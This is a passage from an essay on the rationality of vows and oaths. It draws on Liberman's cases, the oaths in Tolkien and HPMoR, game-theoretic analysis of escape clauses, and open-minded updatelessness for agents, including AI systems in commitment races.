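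Liberman's problem cases involve changes that the person making the vow had no reason to expect. Kim becomes a county clerk in a conservative American state in the early 1990s and vows to uphold the law. In 2015 the Supreme Court legalises same-sex marriage, and the law now requires her to issue licences for marriages that her religion forbids. Christina, a young Southern Baptist, vows to abstain from sex before marriage, but after years of study she concludes that the rule exists to control women. Each must either break her vow or do something she thinks is wrong or pointless. Liberman asks whether it was irrational to make such vows.

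Part of Liberman's answer is that people ought to notice some risks before they swear. In the Book of Judges, Jephthah vows that if he wins a battle he will sacrifice whatever comes out of his house to meet him, and his daughter comes out. He may have been thinking of livestock, but he should have realised that a relative might greet him after a long absence. Liberman says that Kim Davis, the real clerk on whom she bases her example, should also have foreseen the conflict, because the same-sex marriage case was already before the Supreme Court when Davis took office in January 2015. It is irrational to swear if there is a substantial chance that the vow will demand something intolerable, though a very small chance is acceptable.

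To deal with changes that nobody could reasonably expect, Liberman proposes that a rational vow binds only while its maker stays in some role or keeps some identification. Kim vows to uphold the law for as long as she is a clerk, and Christina vows to abstain for as long as she is a Southern Baptist. Liberman compares this with a law against cycling on the pavement. A cyclist can obey the law by walking the bicycle, break it by riding, or move into the road, where it no longer applies. Kim can likewise escape her vow by resigning, and making the vow was rational only if she was prepared to resign.

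This answer works better for lasting changes than for emergencies. Greta belongs to an order that has vowed silence, and she sees a heavy planter about to fall on a monk at prayer. She should shout, but she doesn't leave the order by shouting. Liberman suggests that the vow exists to maintain discipline, so a warning doesn't really violate it. Alternatively, Greta breaks her vow and is right to do so, because saving someone from serious injury matters more than consistency with her own goals. Both replies give the right result, but neither uses her role. Similarly, the swearer should let the neighbour at the fire go because the oath wasn't meant for people like him.

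Liberman is also discussing private commitments, which no rival observes. A rival would care how hard the role is to leave. Suppose the swearer vowed to pursue thieves as the treasure's official guardian but could resign the post. After a theft, yielding is worth 10 more to the swearer than pursuing. If resigning lowers its payoff by less than 10, it will resign and yield, so the rival will take the treasure. Leaving the role must therefore carry a large enough penalty to prevent this, as one of Schelling's forfeits would.

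An exit with a penalty, however, can handle disasters that the swearer didn't think to list as exceptions. Suppose resigning lowers the swearer's payoff by 12. After an ordinary theft, the swearer pursues the thief and gets −6, because resigning and yielding would leave it with −8. If pursuing a particular thief would cause a disaster and leave the swearer with −106, it resigns because −8 is the smaller loss.

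Liberman considers it irrational to make a vow with no exit, but concedes it may sometimes be worth doing anyway. Her example is Harvey, a devout man about to move to a big city, who vows to attend church every week even if he loses his faith. He hopes the habit will preserve his faith. He values the vow for its effect on him, much as the swearer in the threat game values its oath for its effect on the rival. This is close to Parfit's view of the man who drank the drug.

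### Two oaths from fiction

Novelists can write oaths that nobody can break, so they can show the full consequences of a badly worded one. Two fictional oaths with almost opposite designs make it easier to see what effects an oath's wording can have, though they are not evidence about how real agents behave.

In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, the elf Fëanor makes three jewels called the Silmarils, and the tyrant Morgoth steals them. Fëanor and his seven sons swear to recover them. *An Essay on the Sons of Fëanor*, by clotho123, collects several texts of the oath. The prose version commits them to pursue any creature, good or evil, that keeps a Silmaril from them. A verse version covers "foe or friend" and says that no law, love or alliance will protect the holder. The swearers call on Ilúvatar, the creator of their world, to condemn them to everlasting darkness if they fail, which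 makes this an oath in Hobbes's sense.

As The Encyclopedia of Arda's *Oath of Fëanor* recounts, the oath did little to divide the elves of Middle-earth while Morgoth held all three jewels, because he was everyone's enemy. The trouble began when two other people, Beren and Lúthien, recovered one of them. Fëanor's sons then attacked the elven kingdom of Doriath to get it, and later a second settlement, and failed both times. After Morgoth's defeat, the last two brothers, Maedhros and Maglor, stole the remaining jewels from the victors' camp. They had done so much evil by then that the jewels burned them. Maedhros threw himself into the depths of the earth with his, and Maglor cast his into the sea. (The verse oath also promises death to anyone who casts a Silmaril away.)

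The oath's wording covered all of this, since it named friends as well as foes. But the brothers had sworn it against a thief who was already their enemy, and the broad wording doesn't show that they had considered fighting their allies. Before the final theft, Maedhros asks who could release them from an oath sworn in the name of Ilúvatar, whom they cannot reach. Maglor answers that they would do less evil by breaking it, but then goes along with his brother.

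The other oath comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky. The villain, Voldemort, fears that Harry will destroy the world, and makes him take an Unbreakable Vow before trying to kill him. *HPMoR problem* (jes, 2025) paraphrases the vow as forbidding Harry to take any action that he reasonably believes will end the world, and requiring him to choose the smaller harm if he has to choose between harms. The vow never obliges him to act. It releases him if he comes to think that the vow itself would lead to the world's destruction and a friend to whom he has honestly explained the matter agrees.

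| | Oath of Fëanor | Unbreakable Vow |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Commands pursuit | Forbids certain acts |
| Scope | Anyone who withholds a Silmaril, for ever | Harry's own acts that threaten the world |
| Room for judgement | None, since possession is enough | Harry judges what an act would lead to |
| Release | Nobody within reach can grant it | Harry and an informed friend must agree |

A prohibition is safer in unforeseen circumstances because the swearer can always keep it by doing nothing. No number of such vows could require Harry to attack anyone. But he can also do nothing when he ought to act. When Harry hints that killing him might lead to the end of the world, Voldemort replies that keeping the details secret puts the world at risk, and orders him to speak. Harry refuses because the vow doesn't oblige him to do anything.

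Leaving room for judgement also has a drawback, because whoever imposes the vow must rely on the swearer's estimates. When Harry threatens to cause a huge explosion, Voldemort insists that the vow allows no risks. Harry answers that he has estimated the size of the blast and is reasonably certain that the world would survive. Voldemort therefore has to rely on the estimate of an enemy who has strong reason to be optimistic.

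Harry even tries to use the vow against Voldemort, who imposed it. He says he knows dangerous secrets but would have to wake his friend Hermione and consult her before revealing them. Voldemort compliments the tactic and refuses. jes suggests a bolder version, in which the vow keeps Harry from even remembering such secrets, so Voldemort can only hope to learn them by keeping him alive. Harry would then gain from a limit on his own freedom, as Schelling's buyer did.

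The two small games also differ in whether they need a command or a prohibition. The promise game needs only a prohibition, because the swearer vows not to exploit a trusting rival. A vow never to pay blackmailers is also a prohibition. But the threat game needs a command to pursue, which, unlike these prohibitions, can make the swearer pursue someone it never meant to harm.

### What an escape clause costs

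Schelling warned that a visible loophole weakens a threat. In the threat game we can calculate by how much. Suppose the swearer's oath includes a release that excuses it from pursuit after a share *r* of thefts. An ordinary rival leaves the treasure alone as long as he puts the chance of pursuit above 1/3, so the oath still deters him completely whenever *r* is below 2/3.

A release with the same *r* deters just as well as Schelling's lottery, but the swearer can reserve it for the cases where pursuit would do the most damage. Suppose one theft in five happens in circumstances where pursuit would leave the swearer with −106 instead of −6, and one rival in ten steals regardless of the oath. The release covers only those dangerous circumstances, and rivals can't tell beforehand whether they will arise.

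| | Ordinary rival's expected payoff from taking | Swearer's average after a theft | Swearer's average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath without a release | −10 | −26 | 6.4 |
| Oath with a release | −7 | −4 | 8.6 |

The release does not hurt the swearer here, since −7 deters an ordinary rival just as well as −10. If the rival can see when the release applies, he will steal on exactly those occasions, and the swearer's average will fall to about 7.5, which is still better than having no release. But if the rival can bring the release about himself, he will always do so, for example by starting a fire when the oath excuses people who take the treasure because of one. The swearer will then get 4 every time, as if it had never sworn.

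Someone also has to decide whether the release applies. After a theft, the swearer gains 10 by deciding that it does, so a rival will not believe an oath that lets the swearer decide alone. Requiring a friend's agreement, as Harry's vow does, helps only if the friend has no stake in the decision and cannot be bought off, as the holder of the house buyer's bet can be. The friend must also be available, but Hermione is unconscious when Harry needs to consult her.

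In the promise game, if the swearer vows to honour only when trusted, the limit on *r* is again two thirds, but this time the release hurts the rival. If it applies in one case in five, the rival's average falls from 4 to 3.4, while the swearer's rises from 3 to 3.2. The rival therefore has good reason to ask for a narrower clause, whereas a thief would want the widest clause he could get.

### Revising a policy after thinking of something new

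A swearer can write an escape clause only for circumstances it can describe, at least in general terms. An updateless agent has a related difficulty even if it never puts its oath into words, because it chooses its policy using a prior that may have omitted some possibilities. Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in 2023, would let such an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent would then follow the policy that would have been best under the prior it now thinks it should have had.

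This easily settles the case of the fire. If the swearer had thought of fires, it would have made an exception for rescuers in its oath, so it lets the neighbour go.

The harder cases involve rivals. Suppose the swearer in the threat game at first assumes that every rival weighs the payoffs, so it decides to pursue any thief and expects never to meet one. Then somebody takes the treasure, and the swearer considers for the first time that some rivals might steal regardless of its oath. Ordinary updating can't help, because the swearer gave such rivals zero probability, so it needs a new prior.

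The open-minded swearer estimates what share of such defiers it should have expected at the outset, if it had thought of them. It does not count the theft as evidence. If the share is below 37.5 per cent, making and carrying out the threat is still the best policy, so the swearer pursues the thief and gets −6. If the share is higher, it would have done better never to threaten anyone, so it yields. An agent that counted the theft as evidence would yield in both cases, and any rival who knew this would take the treasure.

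The proposal includes a calculation for a version of Chicken in which a perfect predictor moves first. Compared with having the predictor give way, a crash leaves the other driver 10 points worse off, and giving way leaves them 1 point worse off. Driving straight is the best policy only if fewer than one predictor in ten is "crazy", meaning it never swerves. A driver who had never heard of crazy predictors would drive straight however common they were.

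The strongest argument for revising is that not revising defeats the purpose of being updateless, which is to do best on average. If half of all rivals turn out to be defiers, a swearer that sticks to its old prior keeps ruining itself for an average it knows is wrong, and it averages 2, when never threatening anyone would bring 4. The proposal also removes one reason to rush in commitment races, since an agent that commits early can keep thinking and correct its policy later. Its proponents have in mind AI systems that might otherwise commit before they know much about whom they are bargaining with.

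The main objection is that a rival can exploit this willingness to revise. An ordinary rival, who would have left the treasure alone, now has a reason to take it. His theft makes the swearer think of defiers. If the swearer decides it should have expected half of all rivals to be defiers, it yields. The rival then gets 5 instead of 0, and the swearer gets 4 instead of 10.

The proponents accept this and show that no revision method can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They reply that a swearer that had known about defiers from the start would also have chosen to yield. When defiers make up half of all rivals, yielding loses 6 against each ordinary rival but saves 10 against each defier, for an average gain of 2. They also consider a cautious version that refuses to revise whenever that would expose it to exploitation. In this example it would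 go back to pursuing everybody and average 2, but they think it gives too much weight to being unexploitable.

Another critic argued that the swearer should allow from the start for the chance that it has overlooked something. The proponents agree, and think this might prevent some rash commitments. But the swearer still has to decide what to do when it learns what it had overlooked, and it can't work out how common defiers are from a vague allowance for surprises.

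Kokotajlo raised the more serious difficulty that agents could commit to strange and aggressive strategies so that others would become aware of them, revise their priors and give in. The race would then start again, with each agent trying to influence which possibilities the others consider. Proponents answer that a rival has an incentive to make an agent aware only of things the agent would have wanted to know about anyway.

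That answer is right if the agent can set its new prior well. It must estimate the share of defiers, rivals who would steal even from an owner known to pursue every thief, without counting people who only imitate them. But the swearer may never have encountered the idea of a defier before this theft, and it is not supposed to treat the theft as evidence, so it has little basis for an estimate. The proponents mention the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each possibility one has no reason to favour, but the result depends on how the swearer classifies rivals. If it divides them into ordinary ones and defiers, it estimates that half are defiers and yields, whereas if it divides them into cautious, greedy and defiant, it estimates that only a third are defiers and pursues. Soto's worry about agents with different priors therefore applies to revised priors too, since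 two open-minded agents could become aware of the same possibility and still adopt policies that clash.
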